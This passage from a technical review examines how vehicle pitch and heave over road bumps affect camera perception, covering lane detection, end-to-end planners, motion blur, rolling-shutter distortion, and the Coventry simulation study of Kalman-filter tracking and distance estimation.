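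Real lane lines are usually parallel, so the distortion can also be used to estimate the pitch. *WS-3D-Lane* (2022) projects the lines as if the pitch were zero, measures how far the nearby parts are from parallel, and calculates the pitch angle that would make them parallel. On a synthetic dataset the average error was 0.11 degrees. That still leaves a distance error of about 1.2 metres at 30 metres, and lanes that actually narrow would presumably make the estimate wrong. *SUPER* (2020) instead estimates the slope as it fits the lane lines, but its simple road model does not suit frequently changing slopes.

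Newer networks predict the lanes directly in 3D. An early example, *3D-LaneNet* (2018), does not assume a known camera height and pitch, because vehicle dynamics may change them. It still assumes no camera roll relative to the road, but this is a milder assumption. If the body leans by 2 degrees, the road at a line 1.75 metres to the side is only 6 centimetres higher or lower than expected, which causes a distance error of about 4%.

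The design accounts for suspension motion, but there seem to be no published scores for 3D lane networks on a pitching car, so it is unclear how well they handle bumps.

### Steering through a pothole

Some networks predict the steering angle directly from the image, without first producing a map or finding lane lines. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems*, by Shivam Aarya of Johns Hopkins University, is one of the few studies to examine how potholes affect such a network. Aarya built 3D models of 600 potholes from stereo-camera data and found an average depth of 61.7 millimetres. He then calculated how far a Toyota Corolla would lean with one wheel at the bottom of a pothole.

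The calculation treats the car as a rigid body 1,780 millimetres wide, with no suspension, and gives the tilt as arctan(2 × 61.7/1,780), or 3.97 degrees. The reason for the factor of 2 is unclear. If one side of a rigid car drops by 61.7 millimetres, the tilt is arctan(61.7/1,780), or 1.99 degrees. The suspension reduces this further, to about 0.3 degrees for a half-metre pothole at 50 km/h, by the earlier estimate. Aarya acknowledges that leaving out the suspension probably made the angles too large.

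Aarya applied this kind of tilt to dashcam images from Audi and Honda datasets and fed them to a steering network from NVIDIA. He trained a second network to correct the tilted images so that the predicted steering angle would match the one for the original image. After 50 passes through about 500,000 images, the remaining error was about 2.3%.

That figure compares the network's steering output on the tilted image with its output on the original, so the same wrong answer on both would count as perfect. Aarya also gives no error for tilted images without the correction, so we can't tell how much harm the tilt did or how much of it the training removed. Geometrically, a 2-degree lean shifts the road sideways in the camera's view by only about 5 centimetres at any distance, so the harm could be small.

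### Planning a path from a different viewpoint

End-to-end driving networks turn camera images into a planned path. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how such networks respond when the cameras move. The test re-renders nuScenes scenes as if the cameras had a different pitch, height or forward position. In one example with lowered cameras, a planner called DiffusionDrive fails to detect cars stopped at a traffic signal and plans a path into the car in front.

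*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) reports its own model's results on this test, along with results collected for other models. Each cell below gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, then the share of plans that would hit something.

| Planner | Original view | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° |
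|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.68 m, 0.28% | 1.02 m, 0.88% |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m, 0.08% | 0.66 m, 0.15% | 0.96 m, 0.23% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.67 m, 0.11% | 0.96 m, 0.24% |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.70 m, 0.11% |
| World4Drive | 0.48 m, 0.26% | 0.83 m, 0.48% | 0.64 m, 0.36% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.49 m, 0.32% | 0.54 m, 0.30% | 0.69 m, 0.21% |

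VR-Drive, the most robust network, builds a rough 3D model of each scene during training, renders it from random camera poses and learns from those views as well. Hashimoto and colleagues instead add features from a large pretrained depth network to World4Drive, without using extra views. This lowers the collision rate at both +5 and −10 degrees. It also lowers the path error at +5 degrees but slightly raises it at −10.

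Five degrees is more than twice the example bump's largest swing, and most of the planners changed little at that angle. This is mildly reassuring, but path error is a poor measure of perception. AD-MLP, a planner that uses only the car's own motion and no cameras, has a path error of 0.29 metres, lower than every planner in the table. The collision rate should be more informative, but it is noisy. Hashimoto and colleagues' own model appears to become safer with a 10-degree tilt. At the same tilt, the collision rate of BEV-Planner, which they also list as working without images, rises from 0.22% to 0.76%. Tilt cannot affect a planner that uses no images, so the label is wrong, the measurement is unsteady, or both.

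The test also represents a camera that someone has moved and recalibrated, because the model receives the new, correct extrinsic parameters. Those parameters can themselves cause errors. With the cameras 1 metre further forward, Hashimoto and colleagues' model had a path error of 6.61 metres. When they kept the new images but restored the old extrinsic parameters in the step that gives each pixel a 3D position, the error fell to 0.51 metres. The network had trained with only one set of parameters, and correct but unfamiliar ones increased its error more than the changed images did. When a car pitches over a bump, the images change but the parameters given to the model do not, so this particular failure should not occur. However, Hashimoto and colleagues report the swap only for the forward shift, not for pitch.

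## Motion blur and rolling-shutter distortion

The camera-pose tests described so far moved or tilted the camera but kept its images sharp. On a pitching car, the camera also turns while it takes each picture, which blurs the image and, with many sensors, slightly distorts it.

### How far the image moves during an exposure

A camera collects light for a short exposure time. If it turns during that time, each point in the scene leaves a streak. When the car pitches, the front camera's streaks are vertical, and near the middle of the image their length in pixels is about

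$$b\approx f\,\omega\,t_e$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $\omega$ the pitch rate in radians per second and $t_e$ the exposure time. *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) gives the exact version, which works out where each pixel moves between the start and end of the exposure.

At a pitch rate of 0.5 radians per second, the highest that Weber and Kanarachos measured over real bumps, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels produces a 5-pixel streak in a 10-millisecond exposure and a 15-pixel streak in a 30-millisecond exposure. The example bump from earlier pitches the car about half as fast, so it would cause about half as much blur.

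These streaks are equally long at every distance, but distant objects are smaller:

| Distance | Car (1.4 m tall) | Pedestrian (1.7 m tall) | 5-pixel streak, share of car's height | 15-pixel streak, share of car's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 140 pixels | 170 pixels | 4% | 11% |
| 30 m | 47 pixels | 57 pixels | 11% | 32% |
| 60 m | 23 pixels | 28 pixels | 21% | 64% |
| 100 m | 14 pixels | 17 pixels | 36% | 107% |

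Vertical blur leaves the sides of a car fairly sharp but smears its horizontal edges, including the line where the tyres meet the road. With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, a 15-pixel smear at 30 metres covers image rows that the flat-ground formula converts to distances from 26 to 36 metres. A detector could therefore find the car but pass an inaccurate contact point to the distance software.

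Motion blur is worse at night. According to *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024), the light a camera records is proportional to scene brightness, exposure time, the sensitivity setting and the square of the aperture. If the aperture is fixed, a darker scene needs a longer exposure or more amplification, which also amplifies noise. Tripling the exposure time at dusk lengthens the 5-pixel streak to 15 pixels.

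Heave causes much less blur at a distance. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) uses a formula for movement parallel to the image, in which blur is proportional to speed, exposure time and focal length, and inversely proportional to distance. If the body rises at 0.5 metres per second, roughly the peak for the example bump, a 30-millisecond exposure smears a car 30 metres away by half a pixel. At 3 metres, a typical distance for a parking camera, the smear is 5 pixels. Forward motion at 20 metres per second also causes little blur, smearing the contact point of a parked car 30 metres ahead by about one pixel.

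Blur and displacement peak at different times. When a car's body rocks steadily, it turns fastest as it passes through level, so the most blurred frames show the road at nearly the right angle. It stops turning for an instant at each extreme, so the most displaced frames are fairly sharp. In the example car, the two peaks are about 0.2 seconds apart, so a single bump can disturb the distance estimate and the detector one after the other.

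### Rows that the sensor reads at different times

*Minimal Solvers for Monocular Rolling Shutter Compensation under Ackermann Motion* (2017) notes that low-cost car cameras generally have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image one row after another. A global shutter exposes every row at once. If the car pitches while a rolling shutter is exposing the rows, the image shifts up or down before the last row is captured, which stretches or squeezes objects vertically.

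Suppose the sensor reads 1,080 rows from top to bottom in 1/30 of a second, or $s$ = 32,400 rows per second. At the pitch rate and focal length above, the image moves at $v$ = 500 pixels per second. If the nose is rising, the image moves down, in the same direction as the readout. The readout then takes slightly longer to get from the roof of a car to its tyres, and a car $h$ pixels tall appears with height

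$$h'=\frac{h}{1-v/s}=1.016\,h$$

If the nose is dipping, $v$ is negative and the car in the image shrinks by 1.5%. For a car 47 pixels tall, either change is less than one pixel. The gap between the horizon and the tyres changes by the same percentage, which causes a distance error of about half a metre at 30 metres. This is close to the worst case for a camera running at 30 frames per second, because a sensor that reads its rows faster distorts the image less.

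The time difference between rows matters more if the system corrects for pitch. The sensor reads the middle rows about 17 milliseconds after the first, and in that time the camera turns half a degree. Software that applied the pitch angle from the start of the frame to the whole image would misplace a car 30 metres away by 5 to 7 metres, as in the earlier half-degree example. The software needs the readout time to avoid this error, but *Rolling Shutter Camera Self-Calibration* (2026) reports that this value is often missing.

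In *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on global-shutter and rolling-shutter images. They rendered street scenes in a game engine at 32,400 frames per second and built each rolling-shutter image from 1,080 successive frames, taking one row from each. They trained and tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, separately on each kind of image. Its mAP for pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.82 with both shutters. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure, it was 0.60 with the global shutter and 0.44 with the rolling shutter.

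The shutter is probably not the main reason for that gap. The pedestrians walked at no more than 2 metres per second, or 7 centimetres per frame, which would barely distort them. When Hu and colleagues made the pedestrians ten times faster, the gap narrowed slightly, from 0.16 to 0.13, although the distortion should have grown. They had labelled the rolling-shutter images by hand, while the game engine labelled the others. For the slow pedestrians, the hand-drawn boxes were on average 29% smaller in area, and inconsistent boxes would lower the strict score most. Hu and colleagues also moved the pedestrians rather than the camera, so the experiment provides little evidence about camera pitching.

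### Benchmarks with artificial blur

Most measurements of how blur affects perception come from benchmarks that artificially corrupt sharp images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, noise, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, the average precision (AP) of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 to an average of 12.2 across all 15 kinds, a figure that does not isolate the effect of motion blur. A larger image-processing network kept its full lead over a smaller one under most kinds of corruption, but not under the blur types.

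*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested how motion blur affects networks that merge images from several cameras. The networks kept between 46% and 71% of their original nuScenes detection scores, averaged over three severities of blur. Sparse4D had the highest score on sharp images but kept the smallest share, 46%. The larger version of BEVFormer kept 52%. SOLOFusion kept 67% with a short history of frames and 71% with a long one.

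Adding a laser scanner removed most of the loss. Under motion blur, the camera-only version of BEVFusion fell from 0.412 to 0.279, while the version with cameras and laser fell only from 0.714 to 0.698. The latter was still slightly above the 0.693 of the laser alone, so even blurred images added some information. The test did not degrade the laser data, whereas a real bump would also shake the scanner.

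Neither benchmark ties the length and direction of its streaks to the motion of a car's body. Xie and colleagues chose their severities to avoid drastic losses in score. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) increased each kind of damage until they could no longer understand the scene, and set the maximum just below that point. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note that the same severity number can represent very different amounts of damage, even within one benchmark. They also warn that a detector able to handle Gaussian blur, which spreads each point evenly in all directions, may still fail under motion blur.

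Readers cannot convert a loss at "severity 3" into a loss at a given pitch rate and exposure. Body pitch moves the front and rear images up or down, but it rotates the image from a side-facing camera about its centre, which stays sharp. A realistic multi-camera test would therefore need different blur streaks for each camera.

### Recent detectors and real blur

Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, provide evidence from conditions closer to those in a moving car. They used recordings from two cameras behind a car's windscreen, so the blur was real. One was an ordinary colour camera and the other was an event camera, in which each pixel signals changes in brightness as they happen, so there is no fixed exposure to cause blur. They trained YOLOv8x, the largest version of YOLOv8, on the colour images and the detector EvRT-DETR on the event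 data.

The table shows the share of medium-sized objects that each detector found, depending on how fast the objects moved across the image.

| Light and detector | Nearly still | Over 20 pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Low light, YOLOv8x | 43% | 19% |
| Low light, EvRT-DETR | 66% | 60% |
| Well lit, YOLOv8x | about 77% | 11% |
| Well lit, EvRT-DETR | 83% | 39% |

In low light, the colour camera's detector lost more than half of its detections at high speed, while the event camera's detector lost few. Motion blur from long exposures would produce this pattern. Blur is a weaker explanation for the well-lit results, because exposures should be shorter in good light, yet YOLOv8x found even fewer fast objects there and the event detector's results also fell steeply. Something else must make fast objects hard to find, perhaps that many pass close by and are partly out of view. The well-lit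 group of fast objects was also small, at 114.

The speeds are relevant to a bump, since a pitch rate of 0.5 radians per second moves the example image by 17 pixels per frame. However, Feng and Zhou's speeds combine object and camera movement, without separating vertical from sideways movement. Their results show that real blur at night can plausibly halve detection, but not how often the suspension causes such blur.

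Motion blur has also degraded detection outside driving. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), which used surveillance images, the strongest artificial motion blur cut the score of the detector RetinaNet to about a third. In *LOVON* (2025), real blur from the camera of a running legged robot made a YOLO detector miss its target in many frames while the target was in view. A legged robot shakes its camera differently from a car, but the cause is similar, because in both cases the body carries the camera up and down.

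A detector may also give no warning that blur has affected it. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues note that a badly degraded image can produce few or no detections, which software could mistake for an empty road. They add a small network that measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images and flags the image if the distance is too large. The vehicle could then rely less on the camera briefly, but the flag does not recover the missed objects.

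*LOVON* replaces each blurred frame with the last sharp one, which raised the share of usable frames by 25%. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, however, a frame that is 0.1 seconds old shows the road from 2 metres further back, and several blurred frames in a row would lengthen the delay.

### Changing the exposure or the sensor

The most direct remedy is a shorter exposure. In the example, keeping the streak to one pixel requires a 2-millisecond exposure, which collects a fifteenth as much light as a 30-millisecond one. By day, this loss of light may have little effect on the image, but at night it replaces blur with noise. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) found in simulation that a poor choice of exposure time significantly lowers average precision for cars.

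A system can also take several exposures and combine them. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* tested this with exposures of 12, 0.12 and 0.012 milliseconds. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) used four real cameras at once, each with a different exposure time. The short exposures were noisy and the long ones blurred moving objects, so each kept detail that the others lost. This requires either extra cameras or extra frames, and a pitching camera takes those frames from slightly different angles.

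A global shutter removes the stretching and the time difference between rows, but not the blur, because the whole image still moves during the exposure. Rolling shutters cost less to manufacture and use less power, according to Hu and colleagues. Since the stretching over a bump is under 2%, the better reason to pay for a global shutter is that a pitch correction then needs only one angle per frame.

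Event cameras avoid exposure blur but have other weaknesses. When Feng and Zhou tested detectors for both camera types, only 22% of the event detector's boxes above a low confidence cut-off were correct, compared with 78% for the colour detector. The event detector's accuracy also fell sharply when they both removed events and added noise, as happens in a very dark scene. Merging the boxes from both cameras raised AP to 33.3, from 32.2 for the event camera alone and 27.1 for the colour camera alone.

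### Training on blurred images

Training a detector on blurred images needs no new hardware. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), plain YOLOv8 scored 50.8 under motion blur. Four methods that improve the image or its features before detection raised this to about 80, and the paper's own method reached 82.3. The four scored within 0.6 points of one another, which suggests the choice among them mattered little. The study retrained the methods for each kind of image damage, so the blur in the test matched the blur in training.

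Matched training does not always restore accuracy. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) trained a separate detector for each exposure time to find people in the sea from a drone. RT-DETR's AP still fell from 14.3 at 50 milliseconds to 9.4 at 100 and 4.8 at 200. Part of the loss may come from the labels, which mark the person's position at the end of the exposure, while the streak covers the whole exposure. Labels for a car's camera would also have to mark the tyre contact point at a chosen moment in the exposure. The size of the loss does not apply to cars, because the exposures were longer than a 30-frame-per-second camera allows and the people were tiny.

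Chen et al. (2026) argue in *BOCCHI* that a common type of synthetic blur data does not reflect blur from real cameras. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one kind of image damage did not help with others. They instead added copies of the training images in the style of random paintings, which made the network rely less on texture. On Cityscapes, this raised average AP on damaged images from 12.2 to 17.2 and barely changed AP on clean images (from 36.4 to 36.3). Training only on the painted copies lowered AP on clean images to 28.5.

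Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, found that training on artificial bad weather improved robustness at first but could reduce it if it went on too long. Training on artificial blur may have the same effect, though they did not test it.

For a car on a bump, the formula at the start of this section uses the car's measured pitch rates and the camera's exposure times to give the range of streaks to train on. Such training could help a detector find a smeared car, but the distance software still could not determine exactly where in a 15-pixel smear the tyres were at a given moment. That requires a shorter exposure or a record of the camera's motion. An image stabiliser that only shifts the finished frame does not remove the smear.

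## Tracking and distance estimation over a road bump: the Coventry study

A pitching camera can cause tracking errors even when every frame is sharp, because the tracker links each frame to the one before. The most direct study of this is still the 2019 simulation by Weber and Kanarachos at Coventry University. They simulated a car driving over a bump while following another car, and measured how far the tracker's box strayed from the car ahead and how long the distance estimate stayed badly wrong.

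### How the tracker predicts the next box

The Kalman filter in *The Correlation between Vehicle Vertical Dynamics and Deep Learning-Based Visual Target State* keeps eight numbers for each tracked car: the horizontal and vertical position of its box, the box's width and height, and the speed at which each of these is changing. For every new frame, the tracker goes through three steps:

1. It predicts the new box by assuming that all four speeds stay constant. If the vertical position is $y$, its speed is $v$ and the time between frames is $\Delta t$, the prediction is $\hat y=y+v\,\Delta t$.
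2. It calculates the IoU of the predicted box with each detected box, and gives the track the detection that overlaps most.
3. It moves the prediction part of the way towards the detected position $z$, so that $y_{\text{new}}=\hat y+K(z-\hat y)$, and corrects the speed in a similar way.

The filter computes the gain $K$, which lies between 0 and 1, from two noise settings, one for how erratically objects move and one for how inaccurate the detections are. A high gain makes the track follow the detections closely, including their errors, while a low gain makes it smooth but slow to react. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers usually choose both settings instead of measuring them.

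If no detection overlaps the prediction enough, a tracker of this kind continues the track for a while using predictions alone. A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one with a new identity number.

The constant-speed assumption works well when the camera is still. Mahdian, Jani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ego-Motion Aware Target Prediction Module for Robust Multi-Object Tracking* that it fails on a moving vehicle, where the camera's own motion makes a box speed up and slow down even if the object moves steadily. The problem is worst during a gap in detections, when there is no new measurement to correct the prediction.

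### Why a bump defeats the prediction

With a 1,000-pixel focal length and 30 frames per second, the highest pitch rate in the Coventry road tests, 0.5 radians per second, moves every box by about 17 pixels per frame. For a car 1.4 metres tall and 30 metres away, that is more than a third of the box's 47-pixel height. If the filter had predicted no movement, the overlap would be

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1-r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\omega\,\Delta t\,Z}{h}$$

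where $\omega$ is the pitch rate, $Z$ the distance and $h$ the car's real height. Here $r$ is 0.36 and the IoU is 0.47. The focal length cancels out, because a longer lens magnifies the car and the shift equally. Distance doesn't cancel: the same pitch rate gives an IoU of 0.79 for a car at 10 metres and 0.17 for one at 60, so a bump endangers the tracks of distant cars first.

The filter would soon adjust to a steady shift of 17 pixels per frame, but a body swaying at 1.3 Hz reverses direction about every 12 frames. A simplified example shows what happens before the filter adjusts. In each frame, the example filter corrects 40% of the position error and adds 10% of that error to its speed estimate. The box is still at first, then moves at 17 pixels per frame.

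| Frame | Box has moved | Prediction lags by | IoU of prediction and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 pixels | 17 pixels | 0.47 |
| 2 | 33 pixels | 25 pixels | 0.30 |
| 3 | 50 pixels | 28 pixels | 0.26 |
| 4 | 67 pixels | 26 pixels | 0.28 |
| 5 | 83 pixels | 23 pixels | 0.34 |

The tracker recovers if it accepts every match. If it rejects overlaps below 0.3, it discards the correct detection in the third frame, and the track continues at its old speed. By the fifth frame the two boxes no longer overlap, so the tracker has lost the car even though the detector found it in every frame.

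### The instrumented car and its recordings

The CUPAC dataset contains about 2.6 hours of recordings from 14 drives around Coventry over four days. Six of the drives include road bumps. Weber and Kanarachos equipped their Ford Fiesta with a full-HD camera running at 30 frames per second, a laser scanner for reference distances, an infrared camera and a logger for the car's own data. On the last day they added a smartphone, whose motion sensors sat about 11 centimetres from the main camera and so recorded something close to the camera's own motion, which is rare. The dataset is 112.6 gigabytes and freely available.

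The dataset is less useful for studying bumps than its size suggests, because the phone's motion data cover only three drives, all at night, and only two of these include bumps. The phone also took only ten readings per second, which is enough to follow the sway of the car's body but not the hopping of a wheel. A wheel hopping at 11 Hz would appear in the data as a false movement at 1 Hz, close to the body's natural frequency, unless the phone filtered it out first.

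Timing is also a problem, because Weber and Kanarachos synchronised the recordings by hand, matching the first and last frames from each sensor. When the vehicle pitches quickly, a mismatch of one camera frame causes a pitch error of one degree. To compare pitch with the images frame by frame, researchers would probably have to estimate it from the images instead of using the measured values.

### Matching the simulation to the car

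For the bump tests, Weber and Kanarachos used IPG CarMaker, a commercial program that simulates a complete vehicle with its suspension and a virtual camera. They knew the Fiesta's mass and dimensions but not the strength of its springs and dampers. So they tried settings from 0.5 to 2.1 times the program's values for a similar small hatchback and compared the results with five real bump crossings at 19 to 31 km/h. The real bumps were 8 to 12 centimetres high and about 1 metre long.

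For each quantity, the simulation had to achieve an $R^2$ of at least 67% and keep the typical (root-mean-square) error within a limit. $R^2$ is roughly the share of the real variation that the simulation reproduces.

| Quantity | $R^2$ (at least 67%) | Typical error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | 73.5% | 0.51 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Pitch rate | 67.18% | 0.1 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s |
| Speed | 73.15% | 0.92 m/s | 1 m/s |

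Pitch rate matters most for the tracker, and the simulated pitch rate only just passed. The real peaks were 0.3 to 0.5 radians per second, so an error of 0.1 is a fifth to a third of the peak. Weber and Kanarachos also seem to have checked the model on the same five crossings they used to choose the springs and dampers, so it should fit those crossings better than it would fit new ones.

The Coventry researchers checked the virtual camera on five ten-second scenes, four with bumps and one on a flat road. On the simulated flat-road images, YOLOv3 had 92% precision and 93% recall, and Mask R-CNN had 100% and 98%. The box heights and widths and the estimated distances agreed with the real recordings to within about 4 to 6%, which met the 10% requirement. The match is good on average, but a bump takes up only a second or two of a ten-second scene, so averaging could mask a large disagreement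 on the bump itself.

### Eighteen crossings

In the main experiment, Weber and Kanarachos simulated two cars driving along a straight road at the same speed, 30 metres apart, and crossing one bump. They tested speeds from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10, and bumps 8, 10 and 12 centimetres high.

The Coventry researchers chose 30 metres because cars farther away appeared too small to detect reliably. The camera's wide field of view, listed as 148 degrees, helps explain this. A car at 30 metres would be about 13 to 35 pixels tall, depending on the type of lens. An error of one pixel in the bottom edge of its bounding box would change the estimated distance by 1 to 2.6 metres.

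The tracker received the ground-truth bounding boxes, so every error in the results comes from tracking or distance estimation. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN were current in 2019 and are now outdated, but replacing them with a modern detector would not change the bump results.

The first of the study's two measures is minimum IoU, the smallest overlap between the tracker's box and the true box during a run. At 10 km/h it was between 0.84 and 0.88, which is harmless. It fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 as speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. Above 40 km/h, it fell to zero with the 12-centimetre bump, meaning that the tracker's box did not overlap the true box in at least one frame. With the 10-centimetre bump, it was zero at 50 km/h but 0.22 at 60 km/h.

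The second measure is dropout time, which is how long the estimated distance is wrong by more than 50%. It was about 2 seconds at 10 km/h, fell to about 0.9 seconds at 40 km/h and rose to about 1.4 seconds at 60 km/h, long enough for the car to travel about 23 metres.

The car body's pitch and vertical acceleration changed differently with speed. The largest pitch angle was 0.074 radians (4.2 degrees), at 30 km/h on the highest bump. A rigid car of the same length with one axle on that bump would tilt by only 2.6 degrees. The extra tilt makes sense because at around 25 km/h the rear wheels reach the bump half a pitch cycle after the front wheels, just as the nose is dipping. The peak angle fell to 0.068 radians at 40 km/h, but vertical acceleration kept growing and reached 8.5 m/s² at 60 km/h on the highest bump.

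Across speeds, minimum IoU follows the pitch rate and the acceleration more closely than the pitch angle. Its odd recovery at 60 km/h also matches the acceleration on the 10-centimetre bump, which peaked at 50 km/h and then dropped. This fits the way a tracker works, since sudden image movement makes it fail. The distance formula fails when the camera points the wrong way, even if the camera tilted slowly.

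### How much of the tracking loss comes from the settings

The constant-speed assumption alone does not explain a minimum IoU of zero. At 0.5 radians per second, a filter that predicted no movement would have an IoU of 0.47 in the next frame. The IoU would fall to zero within one frame only if the car pitched at about 1.4 radians per second, nearly three times the highest rate in the road tests. At lower rates, the error has to build up over several frames, during which the tracker rejects the correct boxes or gives them too little weight.

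Some of this was deliberate. The tracker gives plausible predictions priority over detections that conflict with them, and Weber and Kanarachos chose the constant-speed filter partly to expose cases where a car's motion changes too quickly for the filter to follow.

The filter's noise settings may have made things worse. As printed, the matrix that describes how erratically boxes move has no scale factor. If the filter measures time in seconds, this corresponds to typical accelerations of about 1 pixel per second squared, while a bump accelerates the image by roughly 1,000 to 4,000 pixels per second squared. If it measures time in frames, the mismatch is much smaller, with the matrix corresponding to roughly 1 pixel per frame squared and the bump producing 1 to 5. The paper does not list the noise setting for the detections, so readers cannot calculate the filter's gain.

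A more responsive filter should do considerably better with true boxes. If it took the box's speed from the last two frames, its prediction during a smooth 1.3 Hz sway that peaks at 0.5 radians per second would be wrong by at most 4 or 5 pixels with the 1,000-pixel lens, and the IoU would stay above 0.8. This is a best case, because the start of a bump is more abrupt and real detections are noisier. Still, the zeros in the Coventry results come from one tracker with one set of settings, so they can't be generalized to all Kalman filters.

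Real detections also introduce a problem that does not arise with the true boxes. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues measure the uncertainty of each detected box and pass it to the filter, which gives uncertain boxes less weight. This is generally sensible, but on a bump, blur could make the boxes uncertain at about the time when the prediction is poor, and the filter would then rely more on the prediction.

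### Why the longest dropout came at 10 km/h

The distance estimate was wrong for longest at the lowest speed, even though the tracker's box was nearly perfect there. An IoU of 0.84 allows a vertical error of about 9% of the tracked car's height, which changes the flat-ground distance by only about 10%, so the tracker cannot be the cause. Weber and Kanarachos also attribute the dropout at this speed to the distance estimator, which used the camera's mounting angle at a standstill and ignored the pitch of the car carrying the camera.

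With the camera 1.24 metres above the road and the car ahead at 30 metres, the distance estimate is wrong by more than 50% once the nose dips by 0.8 degrees or rises by 2.4 degrees. All the bumps were high enough to cause the 0.8-degree dip.

A slower car also spends longer on the bump. The Fiesta's axles are 2.65 metres apart and the bump is about 1 metre long, so the car travels about 3.65 metres between its front wheels reaching the bump and its rear wheels leaving it. The table compares the time this takes with the duration of the dropout.

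| Speed | Crossing time | Dropout | Dropout minus crossing time | Distance travelled during dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.3 s | about 2 s | 0.7 s | 6 m |
| 40 km/h | 0.3 s | about 0.9 s | 0.6 s | 10 m |
| 60 km/h | 0.2 s | about 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 23 m |

The time the vehicle takes to cross the bump accounts for about two thirds of the dropout at 10 km/h, and for nearly all of the difference in dropout between 10 and 40 km/h. The remaining dropout is almost the same at both speeds and lasts about as long as one sway of the vehicle's body. At 60 km/h, this remainder doubles. The tracker also loses the car in this speed range, and a misplaced bounding box gives a wrong distance even after the vehicle's body has settled.

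The explanation is incomplete. The distance should not be badly wrong during the whole crossing, because all four wheels are on flat road for part of it. If the body simply followed an 8-centimetre bump at 10 km/h, it would exceed the 0.8-degree limit for only about a quarter of a second, while the rear wheels were on the bump. Rocking on the springs would add to this, but hardly enough to reach 2 seconds. Weber and Kanarachos may have counted from the first bad estimate to the last, including good ones in between. Their definition, the "time span" in which the error exceeds 50%, could mean either that or the total time for which the estimates were bad.

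The fixed 30-metre gap also makes the result at 10 km/h look more alarming than it is. At that speed, the gap is almost 11 seconds of driving, and few drivers in traffic leave so much room. With an 8-metre gap, the nose would have to dip by 2.9 degrees to cause a 50% error, which is more than a rigid car would tilt on any of the three bumps. At 60 km/h, 30 metres is an ordinary gap of 1.8 seconds, and a 1.4-second dropout lasts most of that time. The two cars never got closer together in the simulation, so the study does not show whether a collision warning would have come too late.

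### Speeds and suspensions outside the tested range

The worst tracking results came at speeds above those tested on the road. The real bump crossings stopped at about 32 km/h, so they cover only six of the eighteen simulated runs, those at 20 and 30 km/h. Weber and Kanarachos call this a potential limitation but assume that the model remains valid at higher speeds. This is a big assumption because vertical acceleration reached 8.5 m/s² in the simulation but only 3.5 m/s² in the validation drives. The higher figure is close to the acceleration of gravity, and a car body accelerating downwards at nearly that rate puts almost no load on its tyres. Small errors in the tyre model or in the limits of suspension travel, which barely matter at 25 km/h, could then change the result.

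Each combination of speed and height also seems to have been tested only once. At 60 km/h an axle crosses the bump in 0.06 seconds, or about two frames, so the lowest IoU may depend on when the camera took those frames. A few repeats with the bump moved by half a metre would show whether the recovery from 0 to 0.22 is real.

Weber and Kanarachos promise an analysis of vehicle suspension in the abstract but report none in the results. They varied the springs and dampers to find the best match with the Fiesta, kept that setting for all eighteen runs, and left the effect of the suspension to later work. The study therefore doesn't show whether a softer or firmer suspension makes camera perception easier, which is probably the first thing a carmaker would ask.

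Two other publications appear to report the same results: Weber and Kanarachos's *Corner Test Cases for ADAS and HAVs* (2020), which they presented at a vehicle-dynamics conference in Gothenburg in August 2019, and Weber's master's thesis of January 2020. The two abstracts describe the same road tests, simulation and sensitivity analysis in almost the same words, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

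### Trackers that correct for camera motion

Dellaert and Thorpe's tracker from the 1990s already corrected for camera motion by estimating the camera's pitch within its Kalman filter. Modern trackers usually estimate this motion from the images. BoT-SORT, a widely used tracker from 2022, compares the background in successive frames to calculate how the camera has moved, then shifts the predicted boxes accordingly before matching. On the example bump, it would move the prediction by 17 pixels. Even if that shift were off by 10%, the remaining error would be less than 2 pixels and the IoU would be 0.93.

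Solano-Carrillo and colleagues warn that BoT-SORT simplifies the geometry in a way that may fail during fast camera motion, as in driving. For a pitching car, this simplification should do little harm. During the 17-pixel jump, the simplified and exact versions differ by less than a tenth of a pixel for a point 50 pixels below the centre of the image. The difference grows to about 3 pixels for a point 400 pixels below the centre, but a car that low in the image is close, so the difference is small relative to its large box.

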